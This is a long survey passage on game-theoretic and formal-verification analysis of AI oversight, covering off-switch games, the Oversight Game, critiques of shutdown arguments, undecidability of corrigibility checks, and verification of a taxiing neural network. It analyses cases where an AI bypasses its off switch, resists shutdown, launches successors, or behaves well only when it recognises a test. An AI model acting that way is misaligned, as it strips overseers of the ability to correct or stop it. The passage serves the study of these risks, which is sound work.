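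Another option is to make each inspection cover more alerts. Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia (2024), in *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management*, propose grouping similar alerts, matching them to analysts with the right skills, and automatically removing some that past investigations suggest are benign. On data from a real operations centre, this cut the backlog over an eight-hour shift by 60%. The method would make flooding harder, but the adversary could respond by making an attack resemble the alerts that the filter removes, so a game model of the new system would have to include that move.

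### Deployment

There appears to be no public report that the Army has deployed the policy. Shah and colleagues described the system as under consideration for deployment in 2018, and the journal version repeated the phrase in 2020. That July, the Army Research Laboratory's *New discovery robustly screens cyberattacks* (2020) presented the work as a foundation for future systems and mentioned no deployment. The announcement also described the resulting policy as robust against any attacker but omitted the condition on the budgets.

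Four years later, Ghadermazi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the alert-queue study, still described the original learned policy as a proposed model that had outperformed current practice. Shah's CV (2024) lists the Army's announcement and software demonstrations at the laboratory between 2015 and 2017, but no deployment. A military operations centre could be using such a policy without disclosing it.

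## Shutdown games between a human and an AI

Most theoretical work on shutdown starts with an AI that tries to help its human overseer, whereas the earlier games had an adversary whose goals differed from the overseer's. Even a helpful AI can have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't complete its task once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Shutdown games model when such an AI would leave its off switch alone.

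### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one human, one AI and one action the AI could take. The AI moves first. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off.

Both players get the same payoff, which is U if the action goes ahead and 0 if the AI is off. U is the value of the action to the human, who knows it. The AI has only a probability distribution over U. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the AI compares three averages:

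```
act        = E[U]
switch off = 0
wait       = E[π(U) · U]
```

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. That average can't be lower than E[U] or 0, so the AI never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard decision-theory result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. Here the information is the human's decision, which reveals whether U is positive.

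Suppose the AI believes the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 8 because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. The gain from waiting shrinks as the AI becomes more confident that the action is good. If it puts the probability of harm at 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

This holds only if the human's choice depends on U. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of its value, waiting would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the better of the other two options. The AI would then try to prevent shutdown whenever it expected the action to do good.

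Real people also make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. For an AI that puts the probability of harm at 0.2, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so it waits as long as e is below 1/3. For an AI that puts it at 0.01, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it stops waiting once e exceeds about 2%. An AI that is completely sure of U waits only for a human who never gets that decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it reasonable in some cases for an AI not to wait for the human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

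However, the AI may be overconfident. If the human errs 5% of the time and the true probability of harm is 0.2, waiting earns 7.4 on average. An AI that wrongly puts the probability at 0.01 will act at once and earn 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human error in the case where the AI's beliefs follow a bell curve and the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It also proves that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

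### An AI that knows things the human doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), each player sees only part of the state, but the two still share a payoff.

Their main example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has some code for deleting the files. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

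| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

For each kind of code, the AI can run it, wait for the human or switch off, so it has 3 × 3 = 9 strategies. For each version, the human can allow the code or stop it, which makes 4 strategies. There are therefore 36 pairs, few enough to list with their average payoffs:

| AI's choice with legacy / modern code | Human allows on both versions | Allows on 1.0 only | Allows on 2.0 only | Stops on both |
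|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act / act | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Act / wait | 1/2 | −3/4 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| Act / off | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Wait / act | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Wait / wait | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait / off | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Off / act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off / wait | 0 | −5/4 | 5/4 | 0 |
| Off / off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AI always waits, the human and the AI can earn at most 1. The only optimal pair of policies earns 7/4. Under it, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern.

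In both cases, the human allows code on 2.0 and stops it on 1.0. This rule is sensible because the human can't see the type of code, but it blocks legacy code that would have worked on 1.0. The AI knows that legacy code gains 3 on 1.0 and loses only 1 on 2.0, so it does better by not asking. Both players are rational and want the same thing, yet the AI bypasses the off switch half the time.

A tool that shows both players the full state, such as PRISM-games, would not capture this. The human in the model would see which kind of code it was and make the right choice every time. Always waiting would then earn 2, so the AI would have no reason to act alone.

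Listing every pair becomes impractical as the number of observations grows. Ten possible observations for each player give about 60 million pairs, and twenty give more than 10^15. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair is NP-hard, like the alert-prioritisation problem.

### Who can make the decision

If the AI's observations add nothing to what the human already sees, the AI can always wait and let the human decide, without any loss of payoff. The AI never needs to wait if the human's observations add nothing to what it sees, because it can then make every decision itself without loss. Both results hold even if neither player knows the full state.

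In the original off-switch game, the AI can always wait because the human knows U and the AI has no private information about it. The opposite case is less reassuring because an AI that already knows everything the human knows, including what the human wants, has no reason to ask in this model.

Communication can create either situation. If the AI in the file-deletion game could tell the human what kind of code it had, the human could decide every time and the pair would earn 2. The AI could do equally well on its own if the human told it the version.

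This might suggest that an AI will defer more often as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it can defer less. In a second file-deletion example there are three versions and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI to wait with both types of code and for the human to allow code only on 2.0. This plan earns 1 on average. If the human sees the full version number, the best plan earns 4/3, but the AI waits only with type B and runs type A without asking.

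When the human sees the full version number, they can stop code on 1.0 and allow it on 1.1. This is right for type B but wrong for type A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. The human's decisions become better on average but worse for type A, so the AI stops asking about type A.

Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can distinguish three types of code:

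| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | −1 | +5 | −10 |
| New version | +1 | 0 | +10 |

Because of type 3, the human should allow code only on the new version. The AI then does best if it runs type 2 without asking and waits with types 1 and 3. If the AI can no longer tell type 1 from type 2, it has to either run both without asking or wait with both. Running both earns more, so it now runs type 1 without asking too.

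Limited communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the AI always waits, but almost never does if it is able to send one extra message. In other games, the AI waits less when the human can send fewer messages. The problem disappears if the AI can send enough messages to report everything it sees, because the human can then make every decision.

These results don't depend on the human drawing sophisticated inferences from the AI's choices. Garber and colleagues also studied a human who ignores what a request reveals and decides only from their own observation. The AI can still wait for this human's decision less often when the human is better informed. Better information for the human can even lower the payoff, which gives the AI a reason to withhold it. When both players are rational, however, more information or more messages never lower the best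 payoff.

One objection is that an AI that skips the off switch to earn the human a higher payoff is doing what the human wants. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out things the human cares about. A designer might therefore require the AI to always wait. The enumeration shows that this lowers the average payoff in the original file-deletion game from 7/4 to 1.

The examples disprove a general rule, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their model also attaches no penalty to asking the human. If each request took enough of the human's time, even the AI in the original off-switch game would stop asking.

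### Many decisions in a row

These games last one round, while a deployed system makes many decisions. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, add a layer of oversight to an AI whose trained policy stays fixed. At each step, the policy proposes an action. The AI chooses to play (go ahead) or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
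|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the AI down |

The main result applies to Markov potential games. These are stochastic games in which a single function Φ, called the potential, tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player changes policy and the other does not, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ. Each player's value can then be split into two parts:

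```
AI's value     = Φ(both policies) + D_AI(human's policy)
human's value  = Φ(both policies) + D_H(AI's policy)
```

Overman and Bayati also assume that D_H never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing in some state. They call this the ask-burden assumption, which means the human gets no separate benefit from the requests themselves.

The theorem is that, under these conditions, if the AI switches from asking to playing in one state and its own value does not fall, the human's value does not fall either. To prove this, note that D_AI does not depend on the AI's policy, so if the AI's value has not fallen, neither has Φ. The human's value is Φ plus D_H, and by assumption D_H has not fallen. Repeating the argument extends the result to a series of such switches, as long as none of them lowers the AI's value.

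To get the off-switch game from the Oversight Game, a modeller limits it to one step, makes shutdown the only correction, gives both players the same payoff U, and removes any penalty for asking. The modeller must also hide U from the AI, since both players in the Oversight Game see the state, and let the AI switch itself off. The AI's choice to play or ask then corresponds to acting at once or waiting, and the human's choice to trust or oversee corresponds to allowing the action or switching the AI off. The players can still choose simultaneously, because the human's choice has an effect only if the AI asks.

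The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the simplest way to meet its conditions is to give both players the same reward. Anything that helps the AI then helps the human by definition.

Overman and Bayati also analyse a version in which the rewards differ and the only correction is shutdown. Let q be the probability that the human oversees, and let W_AI and W_H be the values of letting the action go ahead to the AI and the human. Playing instead of asking changes the AI's value by q · W_AI and the human's by q · W_H plus the burden of answering a request. To satisfy the ask-burden assumption, Overman and Bayati assume that W_H is at least W_AI. Any action that is good for the AI is then also good for the human, which rules out an action worth 5 to the AI and −20 to the human, the kind of action for which the human most needs an off switch.

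They also allow each player's reward to differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. The human then loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from one switch to playing, where the discount factor γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative to the current step's. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so a difference of 0.125 per step would allow a loss of 50, the penalty for one safety violation in their experiment.

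### Learning when to ask

For the experiments, Overman and Bayati used a shared reward with a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small penalty for each request and each act of oversight. They prove that the best joint policy is safe and keeps the total penalty for requests and oversight as low as safety allows. The result requires a human who can recognise unsafe actions and a correction that can always produce a safe outcome.

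A safe equilibrium therefore exists, but the players might settle on another one. With the experiment's penalty of 50, a cost of 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing, the payoffs for one unsafe proposal are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| AI asks | −50.10 | −0.15 |

The human gains nothing by overseeing an AI that never asks, and the AI only loses by asking a human who never oversees. Playing and trusting everywhere is therefore also an equilibrium, and it lets every unsafe action through. Training is unlikely to end there if both players start out exploring, because in this table the AI gains by asking if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. But once the AI never asks and the human never oversees, neither has an incentive to change alone.

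In the first experiment, an AI learned to cross a 15-by-15 grid. Overman and Bayati then made a quarter of the open squares off-limits without retraining the AI, and its usual route cut through many of them. The oversight layer replaced unsafe moves with randomly chosen safe ones. At first, the AI asked often and the human oversaw often. After training, violations had fallen to zero and the players used oversight selectively. The AI still reached the goal, but more slowly.

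A second experiment used language models and 144 small decision problems in which agents use software tools, with 30 held back for testing. Across ten training runs, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky states and the simulated human oversaw in 99.8%. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

The results show that two learners can coordinate without talking to each other. However, a trained program played the human in both experiments, so the results don't show how attentive a real person would be. The remaining lapses could also matter. If they were independent, at least one player would fail in about 0.8% of risky states, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 risky states would be about 55%.

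### What changes if the AI is hostile

All these guarantees rely on the AI and the human having the same or closely related payoffs. We can see how much this matters by treating the table of 36 pairs as a zero-sum game in which the AI tries to minimise the human's payoff.

In the best pair, the human's rule was to allow code only on version 2.0. Against a hostile AI, this rule guarantees only −1/4, because the AI can wait when it has legacy code, and the human will then approve that code on 2.0, where it fails. The most the human can guarantee is 0, for example by stopping everything, so using a hostile AI is no better than having no AI.

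The loss is limited only because running modern code without asking happens to average out at zero. If a crash meant a loss of 50 instead of 5, a hostile AI would run all modern code without asking. The average loss would then be at least 11.25 whatever the human did, since the human would never get to decide. The Oversight Game has the same weakness, because the human can never correct an adversary that always plays, even by overseeing at every step.

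A model checker would find these counterexamples immediately, and removing the AI's ability to act without approval would fix them. In the file-deletion game, the human could then guarantee a payoff of 0 again, even if a crash carried a penalty of 50. But the designer has to enforce this restriction in the real system, for instance by withholding the permissions the AI would need to run code. Shutdown games explain when a well-meaning AI would choose to let a human switch it off, but they give no worst-case bound for an AI that is not well-meaning. Overman and Bayati say that their model is for cooperative agents and complements work on adversarial ones.

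Even if an AI is willing to be shut down, the human must still use the switch well. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people may be unable to judge when to shut an AI down, or may be tempted to keep it running for its benefits. Conitzer instead explores making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second goal. The designer would place the off switch where only an AI with dangerous abilities could reach it, so a weaker AI would do the work and a dangerous one would switch itself off.

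Under this proposal, the AI might delay its shutdown while it makes large changes to the world to ensure that the shutdown succeeds, or launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If it did shut down cleanly, its owners might restart it with a switch that was harder for it to reach.

### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether theory has shown that shutdown is a serious problem. Thorstad focuses on cases where an AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and argues that the usual arguments need further assumptions to show that such an AI would resist shutdown.

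The coffee argument shows that staying on helps an AI achieve many goals, taken one at a time. But an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Predicting whether an AI will resist shutdown would require knowing its goals and how it weighs them.

Thorstad makes a similar point about a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that the model leaves out the human's request. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about human preferences may also object to defying the request. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when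 told to.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training leaves an AI equally likely to have any goal that fits its training data. In some new situations, most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that current models generalise from experience, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another merely because that kind was absent from the training data.

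Thorstad argues that theorists have not shown shutdown to be difficult. The best reply is probably that an overseer who relies on an off switch needs evidence that it will work. The off-switch game also depends on a request changing the AI's mind, and this requires the AI to be uncertain, trust the human's judgement and care about the outcome for the human. Garber and colleagues show that even an AI with the right goals may bypass a rational human when it has private information. An overseer must also be able to stop ordinary failures, which Thorstad's argument about catastrophe does not cover.

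Thorstad also argues that some proposed solutions make AI systems less useful. One proposal trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their runs. When such an agent can choose how long to run, it picks a length at random and does as well as it can within it. Suppose a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 10. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while the neutral agent averages 5.5 coins. If the long run earned 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average about 500.

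Thorstad notes that the training method's developers acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins an agent can expect to collect. They can reply that this loss arises only when the agent can affect how long it runs, and a designer could reduce it by leaving that decision to people wherever possible. With two equally likely lengths, the agent also keeps at least half of the best possible total, although it could keep much less if there were many lengths and only one was valuable. Whether the training is worth this loss depends on how likely the system is to resist shutdown without it. That likelihood has to be tested for each system, because compliance with shutdown requests varies with the model and the setting in tests of current models, such as those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026).

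## Certifying that any given agent will accept correction

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no program can read the code of any possible agent and always report correctly whether that agent will ever resist correction. Such a program would have saved overseers from testing systems one at a time. The proof concerns all possible agents over unlimited time, so a program may still be able to check one particular agent, or to check whether agents will resist correction within a limited time.

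### What Nayebi means by accepting correction

An agent that accepts correction is corrigible. Nayebi starts from five conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 and adapts them to an off-switch game with many rounds. A corrigible agent meets these conditions in every round before shutdown:

1. Once either side chooses shutdown, the agent goes off and stays off.
2. The agent never disables, hides or presses the off switch, and never makes a move that is expected to reduce human control more than doing nothing would.
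3. Every agent it launches also meets conditions 1 to 3 in all later rounds.
4. Within these limits, the agent pursues its task as well as it can.

The second half of condition 2 is meant to catch gradual loss of control. Nayebi tracks this loss with a number between 0 and 1, and the designer decides how much each kind of action adds to it. In shutdown games, the question is whether an agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone, whereas these conditions concern only what the agent does.

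### The reduction to the halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. Nayebi's proof shows that a perfect corrigibility checker could:

1. Suppose a checker always finishes and correctly reports whether an agent has any chance of ever breaking the conditions.
2. Take any program P. Build an agent that runs P in the background and otherwise does nothing. If P stops, the agent disables its off switch.
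3. This agent breaks the conditions if P stops, and never breaks them if P runs forever.
4. The checker's report on the agent therefore reveals whether P stops. No program can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

This result does not depend on the agent's intelligence. The same argument shows that no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

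*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so any test of practical length would find nothing wrong.

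Violations are easier to establish than safety. If a program will eventually do something forbidden, an overseer who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no length of run without a violation is enough to confirm that every safe program is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that duties without a deadline are even harder to check, because no general method can confirm that a program will always respond eventually, or that it will sometimes fail to. If "shuts down when asked" has no deadline, an overseer can't tell a slow shutdown from a refusal. "Is off within ten seconds of a request" is better because a single run can show that an agent broke it.

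### Unlimited time and unlimited size

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem about whether a system will keep its goal forever. The system starts with the goal its overseer authorised and runs one instruction of a program P at each step. If P stops, the system switches permanently to another goal. A checker that could predict for every P whether the system will switch would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Combining several checkers doesn't help, because a combination of programs is itself a program.

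These systems need unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, therefore also considers finite systems. A program can check any one finite system by searching all of it. But no program can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds in all finite systems.

This follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program P, one can write a logical sentence describing a run of P that ends with P stopping. Some finite structure fits this description if and only if P stops. For example, if P stops after a million steps, a structure big enough to hold those steps will fit. If P never stops, a search through ever larger structures will continue forever without finding one that fits.

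Li and colleagues put no limit on the running time, while Gumbau Mezquita puts no limit on the size of the system. Fixing both makes the question decidable. A model checker can therefore check an audit protocol for 10, 20 or 200 tasks, but no general method can settle every such protocol for every number of tasks.

The theorems rule out a method that always works, but a person may still be able to prove a result about a particular system. For example, the escape probability of 1 − d·m/n in the single-violation inspection game holds for any number of periods, because its proof doesn't go through them one by one.

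Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this difference when discussing systems that modify themselves. The paper proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. This conclusion is too strong, because a system that alternates forever between two programs, both proved safe, never stops changing but can easily be proved to stay safe. The proof does imply that a certificate for today's version of a system gives no information by itself about the version that the next round of training produces.

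### What a checker can still do

Li and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply to fixed horizons, restricted classes of systems, or procedures that may decline to answer, but each of these alternatives has a drawback.

With a limit of T steps, a checker can run the program for T steps and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and also much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns "safe" early, the program uses the remaining steps to do something forbidden. If the checker returns "unsafe", the program does nothing.

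A limit on memory also makes the question decidable, but not easy. A program with m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states, or about 10^30 for 100 bits. A language model that reads up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible inputs of full length, so checking it on every input is infeasible even though the halting problem doesn't rule it out.

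A checker that may return "unknown" can be fast and never wrong, but it will fail to clear some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such a program for any given checker. The program searches for evidence that would make the checker certify it, and does something forbidden if it finds any. A checker that never certifies an unsafe program can't certify this one, so the program searches forever and is safe. An overseer would lose little by refusing to run it. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, cases that defeat a checker were atypical and mostly had to be built on purpose, which is less reassuring if the agent's author might be an adversary.

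The overseer could also accept only agents built to a design that comes with a proof that they will accept correction. Nayebi proposes one that gives the most weight to deference to the human, followed by honesty, low impact and task reward, in that order, with a separate term to protect the off switch. The proof for many rounds allows for small errors in what the agent has learned, but unless the designer also limits the size of the rewards, it holds only for an agent that gives the next round less than a third of the weight of the current one. Nayebi says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

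### Checking a fixed number of steps

Nayebi's positive result applies to agents of any design over a fixed horizon of H steps. An agent counts as safe if its probability of breaking the conditions within H steps is exactly zero. Nayebi states that a randomised program can decide this in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The program may answer wrongly, but only with a small probability that the user chooses.

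The program simulates the agent in its environment many times and records a 1 for each run with a violation and a 0 for each run without one. It then adds random noise to the records to protect private data, averages them, and returns "SAFE" if the average is below 1/4.

This test can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that rarely does. An agent that disables its off switch in 10% of runs will average near 0.1 and pass. With enough runs, the test can separate agents that never fail from agents that fail well over a quarter of the time, which is much weaker than the stated result.

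A lower threshold would not fully repair Nayebi's result. An agent could pick random true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula and disable its off switch if they make the formula true. With 40 variables and only one solution, it would fail about once in a trillion runs. Its failure probability is zero exactly when no values make the formula true, so a fast test for a probability of exactly zero would solve the satisfiability problem and thousands of other problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Nayebi's result is therefore very probably false as stated, although sampling is still useful for estimating how often an agent fails.

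### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^N = 0.05,   so   p = 1 - 0.05^(1/N)
```

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
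| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,339 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1 million |

If none of N runs fails, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is roughly 3/N, so making the bound ten times tighter takes ten times as many runs. If one run fails, the overseer needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support a bound of 1 in 10,000.

Even that bound may be too weak for a system in heavy use. If the true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 real runs is 63%. To show that this chance is below 5%, the overseer would need about 584,000 clean runs. The bound also covers only H steps per run, so an agent that launches a successor programmed to resist shutdown at step H + 1 would pass every time.

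### Agents that behave differently when tested

The calculation assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet in use. An agent that can recognise a test breaks this assumption. It could accept correction in all 30,000 tests and disable its off switch in its first real run, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

The agent may not always recognise a test. Suppose it would resist correction in a fraction r of real runs, and mistakes a test for real use in a fraction f of tests. It then resists correction in a fraction f·r of tests, so the bound on r is the bound from the tests divided by f. If f is 1 in 1,000, the overseer can conclude from 30,000 clean tests only that r is below about 10%. If f is zero, the overseer learns nothing about r from the tests. The overseer therefore needs separate evidence of how well the agent recognises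 tests.

Gumbau Mezquita constructs a system that gets a perfect score on every test set and is never safe. At stage t, the overseer tests inputs 0 to t, and the system handles these correctly and every later input wrongly. By the time the overseer adds input t + 1, the system has changed so that it handles that input too and fails only from t + 2 onwards. The construction depends on the system changing in step with the tests, so freezing the system and then testing one more input would reveal the failure.

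The overseer can also make shutdown requests at random moments during real use. The requests then sample the situations the agent actually meets, and the agent has no separate test to recognise. But they can still miss an agent that is waiting for a rare opportunity, and a request that fails may itself be the accident the overseer wanted to prevent.

### The cost of searching when players see only part of the state

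Exhaustive search of a model doesn't depend on sampling. If the model includes the cues that distinguish tests from real use, the search covers strategies in which the agent behaves well only during tests. The amount of computation the search needs depends on what each player can see.

A program can find the best strategy in polynomial time for a single decision-maker who sees the whole state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the decision-maker sees only part of the state, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. It is then as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the horizon is also unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether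 some strategy reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

Adding a player makes the problem harder. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that finding the best joint plan for two cooperating players with different observations is NEXP-complete over a finite horizon, so no polynomial-time method can solve it. The off-switch game of Garber and colleagues becomes such a problem when it runs for many rounds. For two opposing teams, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk proved in 2007 that deciding whether one team has a winning plan is complete for a class believed to be even harder.

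These results concern finding the best strategies. An overseer who only wants to check a fixed protocol can often avoid the computational difficulty by letting the adversary in the model see the whole state, because the time needed then grows only polynomially with the number of states. The resulting bound holds however well the agent can tell tests from real use.

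## An aircraft guided by a neural network

A model can be checked only if it has a rule or a probability for everything that can happen in it. This is a problem for a protocol with a learned component such as a neural network, because nobody can write down what the network will do with every input. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, avoided this problem by replacing the network with an error table, which lists how often the network gives each answer for each true state. They used the method on an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways.

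### The taxiing system

A camera photographs the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet estimates from each picture the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller uses these estimates to decide whether the aircraft should go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft moves, the camera takes another picture, and the loop repeats.

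Boeing supplied two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, because it would then be off the taxiway. It must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to steer back.

The controller's rules and the aircraft's movements are easy to model, but the camera and the network are not. TaxiNet has 24 layers, and a model of the camera would have to cover every picture it might take in any light or weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore left both out. Their model picks the estimates of position and heading at random, based on the aircraft's true position and heading, with probabilities taken from the error tables.

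### From counts to probabilities

Păsăreanu and colleagues divided positions into bands and headings into three ranges, then ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers. The table for heading was:

| True heading | Network judges straight | Network judges left | Network judges right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
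| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 of 7,035 images correctly, a probability of 0.675. It classified the heading as left with probability 0.304 and as right with probability 0.021. In PRISM, this row becomes a single command that applies when the true heading is straight and sets the estimated heading to straight, left or right with these three probabilities. A second table gives the corresponding probabilities for position. Since the controller follows fixed rules and the network's outputs are now random draws, the whole system is a Markov chain.

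*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, uses a coarser version with only three bands across the taxiway, which is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle band, heading straight. The network gets the band right with probability 0.962 and the heading right with probability 0.675, so it gets both right with probability 0.649, and the controller goes straight. In about another 1% of cases, the controller goes straight because two errors cancel out. With probability 0.294 it turns right, nearly always because the network mistakes a straight heading for a left one.

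After this wrong turn, the aircraft is in the right-hand band, heading right, and needs to turn left. The controller turns left with probability 0.743. It goes straight with probability 0.214, which takes the aircraft off the taxiway, and turns right again with probability 0.043, which takes the aircraft past the angle limit. If we include the rarer runs that begin with a wrong turn to the left, the probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is 0.064, and the probability of exceeding the angle limit within two steps is 0.013.

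### The computed error probabilities

The two queries ask for the probability of ever reaching an error state, which the model marks by setting the position (`cte`) or the heading (`he`) to −1:

```
P=? [ F (cte=-1) ]     the aircraft leaves the taxiway
P=? [ F (he=-1) ]      the aircraft turns too far
```

A constant N in the model sets the horizon. Păsăreanu and colleagues published the answers as graphs, without numerical values. Working through the code in the preprint, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), gives approximately these figures for an aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight:

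| Error | N = 4 | N = 4, with guard | N = 30 | N = 30, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |

The guard is a check on the network's inputs that the system runs while it operates.

These error rates would be unacceptable in service, but the system was at an early stage. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and began retraining the network in response to the error tables. The tables showed, for example, that the network did best on the centre line, where most of its training images came from, and did better when the aircraft was heading left than right.

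Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because the system steers only from one waypoint to the next, and a separate planner chooses the waypoints. However, an aircraft passes many waypoints on its way to the runway. At N = 4 without the guard, the two errors have a combined probability of about 2.6% on a single leg between waypoints. Over ten legs, this grows to about 23%, even if every leg starts on the centre line.

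A step is also hard to translate into seconds or metres. In the three-band version, a wrong turn moves the aircraft one band to the side, or about 5 metres. With a hundred bands, the same rule would move it about 16 centimetres. The probabilities are therefore more useful for comparing two networks in the same model than for predicting how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

### Run-time guards

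The guard checks for signs inside the network that its answer is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues searched for patterns of neuron values associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, and turned these patterns into rules that the system can check while the network processes an image. If an image fails the check, the system takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

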